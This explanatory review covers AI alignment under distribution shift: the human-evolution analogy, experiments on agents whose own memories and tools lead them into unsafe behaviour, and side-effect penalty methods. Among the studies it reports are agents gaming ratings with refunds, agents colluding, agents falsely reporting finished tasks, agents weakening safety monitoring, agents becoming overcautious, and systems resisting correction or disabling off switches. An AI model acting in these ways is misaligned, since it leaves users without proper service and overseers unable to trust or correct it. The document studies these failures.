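Suppose flawed training data lead a system to expect answers to logarithm problems to start with a 2. When it relies on this expectation to model a suspension bridge in a storm, its answer conflicts with other figures or the bridge model works badly, and the system can trace the mistake and stop relying on the expectation. Now suppose other flawed data train it to be nice to people but also to make them psychologically dependent on it. This tendency causes no calculation errors. The system might notice it, but whether the system removes it depends on its other tendencies.

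People show the same pattern. A surge of adrenaline helps people escape a tiger but hurts their performance on a maths test, so nervous students learn to calm themselves. Few people make a comparable effort to change their sexual behaviour so that it serves inclusive fitness again.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, extends this to systems that can rewrite themselves. Such a system would fix whatever counted as a flaw by its existing standards. They point out that greater intelligence and discipline would not necessarily make a serial killer kinder, and might well make the killer more dangerous.

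This argument is persuasive about what happens automatically. But the new conditions usually still include people, who can complain, sue, switch the system off or retrain it. No physical law will restore the developers' intention, so they have to do it themselves, and whether the argument holds depends on how well they can.

### Judging may be easier than doing

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge (2024) argues the opposite of the usual claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. In one common way of training language models, a reward model scores the main system's answers. The reward model is often only a small component added to the main system, which suggests to Millidge that judging outcomes is easier than producing them. Checking a proof is also easier than finding one, and young children know what they want well before they can get it.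 Adults mostly suffer from not knowing what they want or from failing to achieve it, and seldom from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Millidge adds that a system can assume something is bad when it is unsure whether it is good, but has no similar default when it is unsure how to do something.

Byrnes illustrates the optimists' view with the example of a super-plague, which he opposes creating even though he doesn't know how to make one. If people can have firm opinions about actions that nobody can yet take, they can train a system on those opinions before it is able to take those actions.

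Soares had answered part of this two years earlier. He expects language models to do well on moral questions before any sharp left turn, so he is not reassured when they do. In another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a system can learn to predict friendly behaviour without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

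Millidge's own caveat seems more damaging, which is that a reward model may have weak spots that a more powerful system could find by optimizing directly against it. A reward model that is right about 9,999 of every 10,000 options generalizes very well by ordinary standards, but it would still fail in the earlier example, where the system examines 50,000 options and picks the one with the highest score. Treating unfamiliar options as bad would prevent many such failures, but a system that rejects everything new can't invent new drugs.

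### Is evolution a fair comparison?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, thinks that AI developers can learn almost nothing from evolution. In Pope's account, the human leap happened because nearly all the learning that animals did had been wasted: in most species, what an animal has learned dies with it. If a brain makes two updates a second, which Pope considers conservative, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced roughly 100,000 times faster than their genes. Developers already put nearly all their computing power into the learning itself, so they have no similar supply of wasted learning that they could suddenly start to use.

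A gradual change can still undermine a proxy, so Pope's other objection matters more here. A modern child's brain learns from ice cream from the start, rather than training in the Stone Age and encountering ice cream only after training ends. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs of one design, so it isn't surprising that different data produced different behaviour.

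Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of training, so he invented Ev, an imaginary designer of human drives. People keep learning throughout their lives, and the results still drift from what Ev intended. A system that keeps learning from data it helped to create is also in a new training run, which nobody planned.

Pope also sees some danger in AI systems that refine their own training data, which could enter "strange feedback loops" that lead them away from human values. Pope thinks this is manageable, mainly because a system trained to act a certain way in one circumstance will act similarly in similar circumstances. That is less reassuring about a system that keeps creating circumstances unlike any before. Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic clash between any of them. But the advances are technical improvements,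 such as cheaper ways to train a model across many small chips, and none changes a system's environment the way humans changed theirs when they went from picking fruit to refining sugar.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead compares gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's internal numbers, to dog breeding. Breeders choose how dogs live and which ones reproduce, much as developers choose the data and the rewards. Many breeds now rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might not be safe, because they could replace humanity with owners who loved them more.

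Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training and evolution differ, but think that some of the differences make things worse. The instructions for building a human had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, and they suggest that genes that made people care about their friends were a simpler solution than a complete guide to faking it. This account of why friendship evolved is a guess. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers directly and can store a vast number of separate patterns for seeming friendly. The essay on breeding draws the opposite lesson from this precision, since a method precise enough to store fake friendliness can also store the concepts behind real friendliness.

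Still, as Byrnes states in a comment elsewhere, a mind need not want what its training rewarded, even if it fully understands both the reward and the training. Humans are the only known example, since no other animal understands inclusive fitness. One example proves that this can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it would happen under a different kind of training.

### Goals held as concepts

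Evolution had to attach human drives to things that people could sense, because nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the argument of the pessimist, Doomimir, relies on people having lacked that concept.

Language models do have concepts of what people want. The essay on breeding describes models that recognize when a user in distress holds an irrational belief and gently guide the user back towards reality. If that is right, a concept with no simple sensory cue is directing the model's behavior. This difference could be very important, because a forager who understood and wanted nourishment would have tasted the syrup and gone on eating figs.

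The essay acknowledges that having a concept doesn't guarantee acting on it. A model could memorize a document describing its intended character and still play a villain. When models fail distressed users, they usually do so by endorsing the users' delusions, because training also rewarded them for pleasing users and that proxy outweighed the better one.

A concept can also fail to settle new cases. Even if Ev had written "descendants" into the human mind, Ev would still have to decide whether a person with some substitute for DNA counts as one. "Help the user" has a similar problem once a system can change the user. Carroll and colleagues' long-term recommender served users well by their current tastes, which it had altered, but gave them almost nothing of value by their original tastes. Developers could specify which tastes count, but only if they thought of the question in time.

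This is probably the most important difference between language models and early humans. It weakens the premise that a system learns a proxy that was only correlated with the intended result in training. How much depends on whether the concept still controls the system's behaviour when another disposition conflicts with it, and we can't determine that from the human case.

### Drives that lasted

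Some human drives have kept their original effects through every change in environment so far. Aversion to pain evolved because it helped people avoid injury, and it still does. People also still eat when they are hungry. Sotala and others take such cases as a sign that the original design is working.

A drive can persist while the behavior it produces changes. Byrnes lists ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl among inventions that satisfy human drives more directly than anything before them. The drift he describes happens over generations, as a culture gains the technology to make such things. He doesn't think every person is bound to pursue the strongest available reward; he himself, for example, has no wish to take cocaine.

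Byrnes also suggests one reason why people's deepest values, such as friendship, have held up comparatively well over the last 100,000 years. Those values grow out of social instincts, and until recently no technology could imitate another person convincingly. Chatbots that act as friends may change this. Character.ai, a company that offers them, claimed to be serving 20,000 queries a second.

Dispositions can also restrain each other. The reviewer who objected to the sucralose example would like to kill every mosquito in the back yard, but doesn't spray because the poison would also kill butterflies and fireflies. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system needs only one preference it can never fully satisfy to keep taking more resources. This doesn't quite answer the reviewer, who spares the mosquitoes because two preferences conflict. A system with a few well-aligned dispositions might likewise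 avoid the worst options even if other dispositions had gone wrong. That would depend on how strong the good dispositions were, and on whether the system could satisfy the bad ones without side effects that conflict with the good ones.

### Staying in the loop

Byrnes examines three hopes that don't depend on how human history turned out. One is that people will take part in almost every step of discovery, so they could judge each new option before going further. Most people used AI in this way when he wrote. Byrnes doesn't expect this to last, and it already seems to be ending in mathematics, where some systems go from conjecture to checked proof with minimal help. He also sees a confusion in plans to have AI do the research that would make AI safe. Tools that made researchers 50% more productive could leave people involved, but tools that made them ten times as productive, or replaced them,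 would have to be the autonomous systems that the research was meant to prepare for.

Another hope is that a system could work alone and still apply its inventiveness only to its task, such as choosing a site for a solar cell factory. Byrnes asks what would stop it from also inventing new ways to satisfy its own drives. Soares has argued that open-ended thinking leads a system to reflect on itself, and that this leads to trouble. Byrnes isn't sure, and considers this step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".

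He also worries about systems that only do what people ask. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses despite the risk of a catastrophic leak, so an obedient system would help with it. A system that tried to talk them out of it would need better judgement than theirs, and developers could not get that judgement by training the system on human preferences.

Developers might also do better than Ev, who never managed to make people want high inclusive fitness. They can look inside a system and try to give it the right goal explicitly. Byrnes grants only that this isn't certain to end in disaster. He leans towards pessimism, "although who knows", because he thinks the goal would have to survive unlimited rounds of new ideas without further correction, and that nobody has ever permanently fixed a learned concept in a mind.

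He also mentions an option he calls a cop-out: developers could give AI systems social and moral drives somewhat like human ones and then accept whatever the systems came to want, as people do with the next generation. The shift would continue but would no longer count as a failure, because that judgment depends on how success is measured, as it does with the small families in Uppsala.

### How fast is fast enough?

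The argument depends most on the premise that correction comes too slowly. Without it, the other three premises describe what happens when ordinary software meets a situation its makers didn't foresee, does something unwanted and is repaired. The human story also gives the least guidance on this premise. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer watched over evolution, paused it, tried out clever test cases and made changes.

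In the moving-optimum model, a population lags behind the optimum by an amount that depends on how fast the environment changes compared with how fast the population can respond. Developers can retrain an AI system in far less than a human generation. But the system may also change its surroundings much faster than people changed theirs, and nobody has measured either rate in a way that allows a comparison.

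Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an argument that doesn't depend on speed. They argue that developers can learn from mistakes only while a system is too weak to do irreparable damage. After that, methods that worked on weaker systems have to work the first time on a stronger one, which they compare to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus answers that they give no clear reason to expect such a sharp divide between the two stages. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the one before, developers can use each one to help make the next safer. The reviewer who wrote about mosquitoes adds that there ought to be a period in which an AI system might be able to defeat humanity but might also lose. A system that acted to avoid retraining would have a reason to attack during that period, while its chances were still poor.

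A long middle period would help only if people used it to correct the systems and the systems allowed it. A system's willingness to accept correction is itself a trained disposition. If it persists in new conditions, developers can repair the other dispositions as they fail. If it fails first, as Soares predicts, faster retraining won't help much, because the system may hide its faults or resist the repair.

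Successfully repairing a system does not undo the changes it has already made to its environment. After researchers switched off the algorithm on X, users went on following the accounts it had led them to. Similarly, a developer who retrained an AI system would still have to deal with the software it had written, the companies it had set up and the habits people had formed around it.

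## What happens when today's AI agents work in surroundings they have altered?

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, carries out the commands it writes, and shows it the results. Developers usually keep the model's weights fixed while it works, but it can write files and code, store notes, build tools, and influence other agents and the people it works with. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes six agents that had their own virtual machines, email and chat accounts, and that kept their identity, routines and memories in text files. They adapted mainly through changes to these files.

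Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write such an arrangement as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the task, M(x) is what the agent looks up in its memory, θ is the fixed weights, and y is what the agent does. The agent then adds a summary of y to its memory, so the same task can lead to different behaviour next month even though θ is the same. If the memory makes new tasks unlike those in training, this is a self-generated distribution shift without any retraining. In Byrnes's terms, the memory also gives a fixed model a simple kind of accumulation.

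A failure counts as self-made only if the agent changed its surroundings, one of its trained dispositions then failed, and the change caused the failure. Causation is the hardest of these to establish, because long contexts, vague instructions and flaws the model had from the start can all produce similar behaviour.

### Notes from harmless work

Zhao and colleagues had agents built on seven models do harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and store short notes on how they had done them. When the researchers then gave the agents harmful requests, the agents built on each of the seven models carried out more of them than they had without the notes.

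Longer prompts alone can make models behave worse, so the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. These are the results for five of the models on one web test:

| Model | Harmful requests carried out, no notes | With notes | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
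| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

So length explains little of the increase. The notes recorded how to get things done but not when to refuse, and agents that looked up more of them behaved worse. Safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

However, some of these agents may have been disposed to do harm all along. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household test, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the notes had taught the agent to format its commands correctly. The agent's earlier response had been safe only because its commands were badly formatted.

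The researchers also mixed in notes from harmful tasks. Notes about refusing these tasks kept the agents safer but made them worse at ordinary tasks, apparently because they refused too often. An agent's past work can therefore make it too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger effect in a coding agent that spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarizing the strategies that worked. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when given its summaries. The share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references and decide for itself reduced this share to 13.1%, so part of the problem was how the developers had presented the summaries.

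Their most suggestive case is a customer service agent that dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after giving a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. Ratings are a proxy for good service, and the agent had found a way to raise them at its employer's expense.

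This comes close to meeting all three conditions, but Shao and colleagues measured safety with only ten test requests at a time. For their main experiment, they wrote the memories by hand in 40 cases covering sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models followed a misleading pattern in these memories more than 60% of the time, and did nothing unsafe without them. This result is better evidence that a bad memory causes bad behaviour, and it also means that the agent need not have made the memory itself.

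Notes can also do harm just by accumulating. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent that kept adding notes from its successes and failures, without ever consolidating them, eventually performed worse than one with no memory. An agent that breaks a rule after accumulating notes this way may simply be confused.

### Tools and working routines

An agent can save a small program it writes for one job and reuse it in the next. Shao and colleagues tested how this might go wrong by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent had to unpack an ordinary archive of files, then a second archive that might contain a file path designed to place a file outside the chosen folder. Agents built on eight leading models acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks. Some failures came from a security hole in the saved program, and others from the agent using a sound program carelessly.

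The agents did make these tools, but a model that writes insecure code and later reuses it already had the flaw when it wrote the code. To show that reuse caused the problem, researchers would have to compare these agents with others that wrote a new tool for the second task. Another example from Shao and colleagues better fits the idea of a changed environment. An agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers, which was adequate for the customer records it was made for. The agent then used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

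Shao and colleagues also let an automatic search redesign the steps a system followed to write code, scoring each design only on coding ability. The search replaced a single attempt with three attempts and a step that picked the best one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to choose the more detailed answer, and a harmful program has more detail than a refusal.

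The new routine may have caused this fall without making the model any less willing to refuse. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³), which is close to the observed figure. This is only a rough check, because attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent.

### Taking over a half-finished job

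Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's real goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. By then it had put more than 95% of its portfolio into profitable, high-emission companies. It had to notice that the first phase was over, buy cleaner stocks and sell the old ones.

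All four models did worse after a longer first phase, and they were more likely to keep the old stocks than to buy more of the wrong kind. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, even after a first phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of text), and it only occasionally failed to sell everything it should have.

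Arike and colleagues tried to find out why the weaker models drifted. When they replaced the first phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, the models generally drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, models drifted more as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that models copy the pattern of the replies presented as their own, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If so, the transcript in the prompt matters more than the portfolio, and an agent that could see its holdings but not its past replies might have sold those holdings.

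The wording of the instructions also affected drift. In another version of the experiment, the researchers sent the agent news and emails that favoured the opposite goal. Drift fell significantly in every model when the instructions stated the real goal emphatically. When the goal was profit and the instructions stated it less emphatically, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is complete drift. In these runs, the agent drifted in response to changes that the researchers, rather than the agent itself, had made to its surroundings.

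In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, which showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some models that recognized the right goal still failed to pursue it fully. Part of GPT-5 mini's problem was again the wording of the instructions. It struggled when they did not explicitly say that money already invested counted as part of the budget to use, and recovered when they did.

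The researchers also tested models on their own past work. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the original instruction to reducing emissions without announcing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched. An agent's record of sensible work can therefore mislead it later, though here it was misleading because the researchers had changed the goal.

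### Two copies of one model

When an agent is in conversation, the other speaker is part of its surroundings, and each message it sends affects the reply. In 2025, Anthropic reported on conversations between two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 that had been given almost no instructions. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic, which had not trained the model to do this, called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who had set up such experiments recalls the same progression in basically every transcript.

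When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before any spiritual material appeared. The later behaviour therefore depended on the copies staying in a conversation they had been steadily changing. They had no task, so it is harder to say that a disposition failed. The same state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of tests in which the model did have a task or role, including some harmful ones. Whether drifting into poetry counts as a failure in those tests depends on the task, since it may be better than continuing a harmful one.

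A plausible explanation is that a friendly model answers warmth with slightly more warmth, and its copy does the same. Pairing it with a less effusive model would test this. Anthropic later repeated the experiment on seven models, and *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on the results, reports that the models tended towards different subjects. Consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but Claude Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself. So what a pair ends up discussing seems to depend on dispositions the model already had.

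### Larger groups

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied groups of eight agents that repeatedly chose whether to collude. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's money grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20% and the others kept what they had. Colluding therefore makes money on average only when its chance of success is above one half.

The researchers had trained some agents not to collude. When collusion needed at least four agents to succeed, this training reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the method. In later rounds, agents saw that collusion had worked, and more of them joined in. When collusion needed at least six or eight agents, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. The agents were responding to evidence created by their own choices, and that evidence could undermine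 the training or reinforce it.

It is less clear whether the rise in collusion was a failure of alignment. In the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, colluding meant sharing information, and the agents reasoned about it as a coordination problem. They may have been learning what the others would do without becoming any less inclined to follow a rule. The agents also received the history of earlier rounds in their prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changes in the group from the effect of changes in the prompt text.

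Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of its agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. It also found that their later posts moved away from the personality they had declared, and that this drift was greater in agents that interacted more. But a declared personality is a line of instructions and may never have had much influence on the model. Also, although the people who run these agents can't post directly, they can change an agent's instructions, which would produce the same pattern.

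Other studies of Moltbook found more stability. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a "stable society" from the fifth day. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the average content of posts settled quickly while individual agents remained diverse, and that no agent kept its influence for long. It attributes this to the lack of a shared social memory.

*TerraLingua* (2026) gives agents such a memory and compares the result to niche construction. Its agents live on a grid, need food, have limited lifespans and can reproduce. They can also leave written notes that outlast them. Some left path markers that other agents later used to find food, which is ecological inheritance in the full sense. Later in one run, an agent posted an order for everyone to report to certain locations, others answered with manifestos for freedom, and in another note an agent threatened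 "destruction" for unauthorized collaboration. The agents clearly changed the environment for later agents. However, they had no assigned objective to depart from, and the researchers had given them varied personality traits, which may account for some of the conflict.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use, since its agents had real email accounts and control of their computers for two weeks. It documents eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed strangers, damaged their own systems, or passed unsafe practices on to each other. Several agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which could mislead any agent that relied on the report. But twenty researchers were interacting with the agents, some trying to make them fail, so many of these cases may show only that the agents were easy to trick. Agents can also alter the systems people use to catch such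 problems. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that no isolated society of agents can keep improving itself and stay safe. In their model, the agents retrain each round on a sample of their own output, and training does not reinforce behaviour missing from that sample. For example, a cautious response that makes up 0.1% of the output has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. This is a reasonable worry about retraining, but it doesn't apply to agents with fixed weights, which can't forget in this way. Moltbook is also not isolated from people.

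### An experiment with three conditions

To find out whether an agent's own changes cause its failures, researchers could test the same agent in an unaltered environment, in one it has altered itself, and in one that something else has altered to the same degree. The refund case would be a good place to start:

1. Let an agent serve simulated customers for 100 rounds and store notes as it goes.
2. Have a different model serve the same customers and store notes of similar number and length.
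3. Start three fresh copies of the first agent, one with no notes, one with its own and one with the other model's.
4. Give all three the same new requests, with the same instructions and the same amount of text in the prompt.

Because the weights are fixed, the three copies differ only in their surroundings. Biologists can't do this with people, who change along with the places they live in. These are some possible results, with invented rates of unsafe behaviour:

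| No notes | Own notes | Other model's notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | The flaw was there from the start |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | Such notes do harm whoever writes them |
| 5% | 20% | 5% | The agent's own changes are the problem |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | The agent copes with its own changes but not with another's |

It is hard to decide what counts as an equal alteration. Agents differ greatly in how much they change their surroundings. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), the average number of separate memory entries after ten cycles ranged from 5.7 for one model to 31.7 for another. Researchers can match the amount of text, but if they also match every lesson in it, the two sets of notes will differ only in who wrote them. That would test whether models trust their own words more, a possibility Menon and colleagues raise, but not whether an agent's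 search for high ratings leads it to harmful lessons more often than chance would.

A fourth group could test that. Its agents would also write their own notes, but the researchers would shuffle the ratings among conversations so that giving refunds no longer earned higher ratings. If these agents stayed safe while the ordinary ones did not, the loop between action and reward would be the cause.

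The experiment would also need many separate runs, since a single generous refund can change everything that follows in that run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 20%, researchers would need about 75 independent runs in each condition. Asking one agent 75 questions would not be enough, because all its answers would depend on the same notes.

None of the studies above has all three conditions in a matched form. Zhao and colleagues compared agents with and without notes and controlled for length, but did not test agents with another agent's notes. Arike and colleagues came closest by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's records as well as their own. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude's record than when it continued its own. Claude never bought the wrong stocks when it continued its own record, but sometimes did when it continued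 GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they are consistent with Menon and colleagues' finding that good models can inherit drift from a weaker one. Drift may depend more on how well the previous agent did its work than on whether it was the same agent.

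## Could an AI system be made to keep its surroundings close to those it was trained in?

Termites regulate the temperature inside their mounds, which is an example of counteractive construction. An AI system powerful enough to remake its surroundings could similarly keep them close to those it was trained in, so that its trained dispositions would continue to work.

Natural selection tied the termites' building to what their larvae needed, but nothing similar guarantees that an AI system would maintain the conditions that matter to people.

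### What would it hold steady?

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only aim was to stay in familiar situations. Each agent kept a statistical model of what it had seen so far, and its reward at each step was

reward = log p(new situation)

where p is the probability that the model gave to that situation. In a calm world such an agent could simply do nothing, so the researchers chose worlds that become disorderly on their own. In the game Tetris, blocks pile up unless the player clears them, and the agents learned to clear them. Others learned to dodge fireballs or keep a simulated body balanced.

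An agent that seeks stability may first have to go through a good deal of change. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter. Building is unfamiliar to the robot, but once finished, the shelter shields it from changes in the weather.

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) proposes the same kind of reward for a system that influences energy use in an office, where it would hold the workers' habits steady. That may be harmless, but Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service also ended up with very steady surroundings, because only one type of user was left. An agent rewarded for steady surroundings also steadies only what it observes. Similarly, an assistant trained on approval might keep its ratings constant while its help got worse, just as a thermostat next to a lamp reads a steady temperature in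 a cold room.

In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) simulated an agent and an environment that adapt to each other. The agent crosses a grid of 64 squares to reach a goal. It prefers open squares to closed ones but has to step on a square to find out which it is. Each visit makes a square more likely to be open next time, much as walkers wear a short cut across a park. When the agent learned slowly and the grid changed easily, the agent kept heading for its goal and wore an open path without knowing it. An agent that learned fast in the same grid kept expecting mild surprises, because its visits kept changing the squares it was trying to predict.

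The slow learner's success depends on the assumption that walking on a square can only improve it. If heavy use turned squares to mud, the same persistence would have ruined the route. Success in the model means satisfying the agent's own fixed preferences, so the result doesn't show whether a path that suits the agent would suit anyone else.

### Knowing one's own proxies

Bruineberg and colleagues mention that they could have told the agent how its steps change the grid. It would then have planned a good route and made it deliberately, so in their model foresight would lead to more niche construction.

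Whether foresight would restrain an AI system depends on whether the system uses the proxy as a clue to something else it wants or wants the proxy for its own sake. The forager that boiled down fig juice would have a reason to give up the syrup if it used sweetness only to find nourishment, but not if it wanted sweetness itself.

People sometimes restrict their own choices because they also want something else, such as better health. Someone who can't resist crisps may avoid buying them, and people who take GLP-1 drugs weaken their appetite. An AI system might have a similar motive if it wanted to help its users as well as please them, and foresaw that a new feature would please them without helping.

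But people also benefit from being inconsistent. Crisps in a shop tempt them less than an open packet at home, so they can decide in the shop not to buy any. A system that gave next month's approval as much weight as today's would be just as tempted while planning as when the approval was within reach. Foresight also can't prevent effects that nobody predicts, and the yam farmers could have understood their hunger perfectly without expecting mosquitoes.

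### Charging for lost options

Designers could instead build restraint into the reward. An agent that carries a box across a room should walk around a vase, but an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh:

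total reward = task reward − β × deviation

The number β sets how much side effects matter. To measure deviation, they compare the actual state of the world with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The steps are:

1. For every possible state, work out how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline.
2. Work out how easily the agent could reach it from the actual state.
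3. Average the reductions over all states, and ignore any gains.

They call this average relative reachability. In the measure's simplest form, a state counts as 1 if the agent can reach it at all and 0 if it can't.

One of their tests is a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, in which a crate blocks the agent's way. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. It can push the crate into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a longer route and push it sideways. Suppose there are 20 possible states, and the routes have these invented lengths and effects:

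| Route | Steps | States lost | Reward, no penalty | Reward, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate into the corner | 5 | 12 of 20 | 45 | 39 |
| Crate sideways | 7 | 2 of 20 | 43 | 42 |

Without a penalty, the agent pushes the crate into the corner. With any β above 4, it takes the longer route. An older measure depends only on whether the agent could restore the original state exactly. It can't in either case, because even after a sideways push it ends up on the wrong side of the crate. The agent then loses the same 10 points on both routes, so it goes back to pushing the crate into the corner.

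The choice of baseline matters just as much. The obvious baseline for keeping a system's surroundings close to those of its training is the world as it was at the start. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a toy model of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With relative reachability and this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change. An AI system that protected the world of its training in the same way might resist a new law or a new medicine.

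Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates another. One agent earned points for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The best baseline in these tests was the state that would result if the agent skipped only its latest action. With that baseline, the agent left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

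That solution largely gives up on the termites' kind of stability, because the penalty applies to each change only once and the changed world then becomes the starting point for the next comparison. Doing nothing is also not always a safe standard. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the penalty would not discourage it from spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill the coffee anyway.

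### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve rather than in which states it could reach. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Let Qᵢ(a) be how much of goal i the agent could still achieve after action a. The penalty adds up the changes over all the goals:

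penalty(a) = sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

They divide this by the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing, multiply by a weight λ, and subtract the result from the task reward.

A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including whatever its designers really wanted. The auxiliary goals therefore don't have to include the right one. Turner and colleagues chose them at random, and in the crate test five such goals were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. Their full method passed all five of their gridworld tests, while an ordinary learner failed three.

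The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized for becoming more able to achieve its goals, as well as less able. This matters when the designers want to switch the agent off. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve far more than one that gets switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

In these tests, the penalty can stop the agent from finishing its task. Finishing ends the episode, and the agent can then achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty for finishing is λ. Finishing earns 1 point, leaving a net score of 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes if λ is above 1.

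### Removing one incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to make an agent indifferent to one part of its surroundings. They call a part delicate if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what state it should be in, and give a person's political beliefs as an example. The designers estimate how the delicate part would develop if the agent acted in some default way. They then score the agent's actions as if the delicate part had developed that way, whatever the agent actually did to it.

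In one small example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The agent can go the long way and get a soft ice cream worth 1 point, or push the person into the river and get a cold one worth 10.

| Plan | Ordinary score | Score with the person held in place |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Push, then take the short way | 10 | 0 |

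An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent trained on the last column takes the long way, because pushing seems to leave the short path blocked. If the person falls in by accident, this agent does use the short path, so it still responds to changes but has no reason to cause this one.

Farquhar and colleagues also used the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as the delicate part. Their method slowed the drift in those interests without noticeably reducing accuracy. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. Interests drifted even when recommendations were random.

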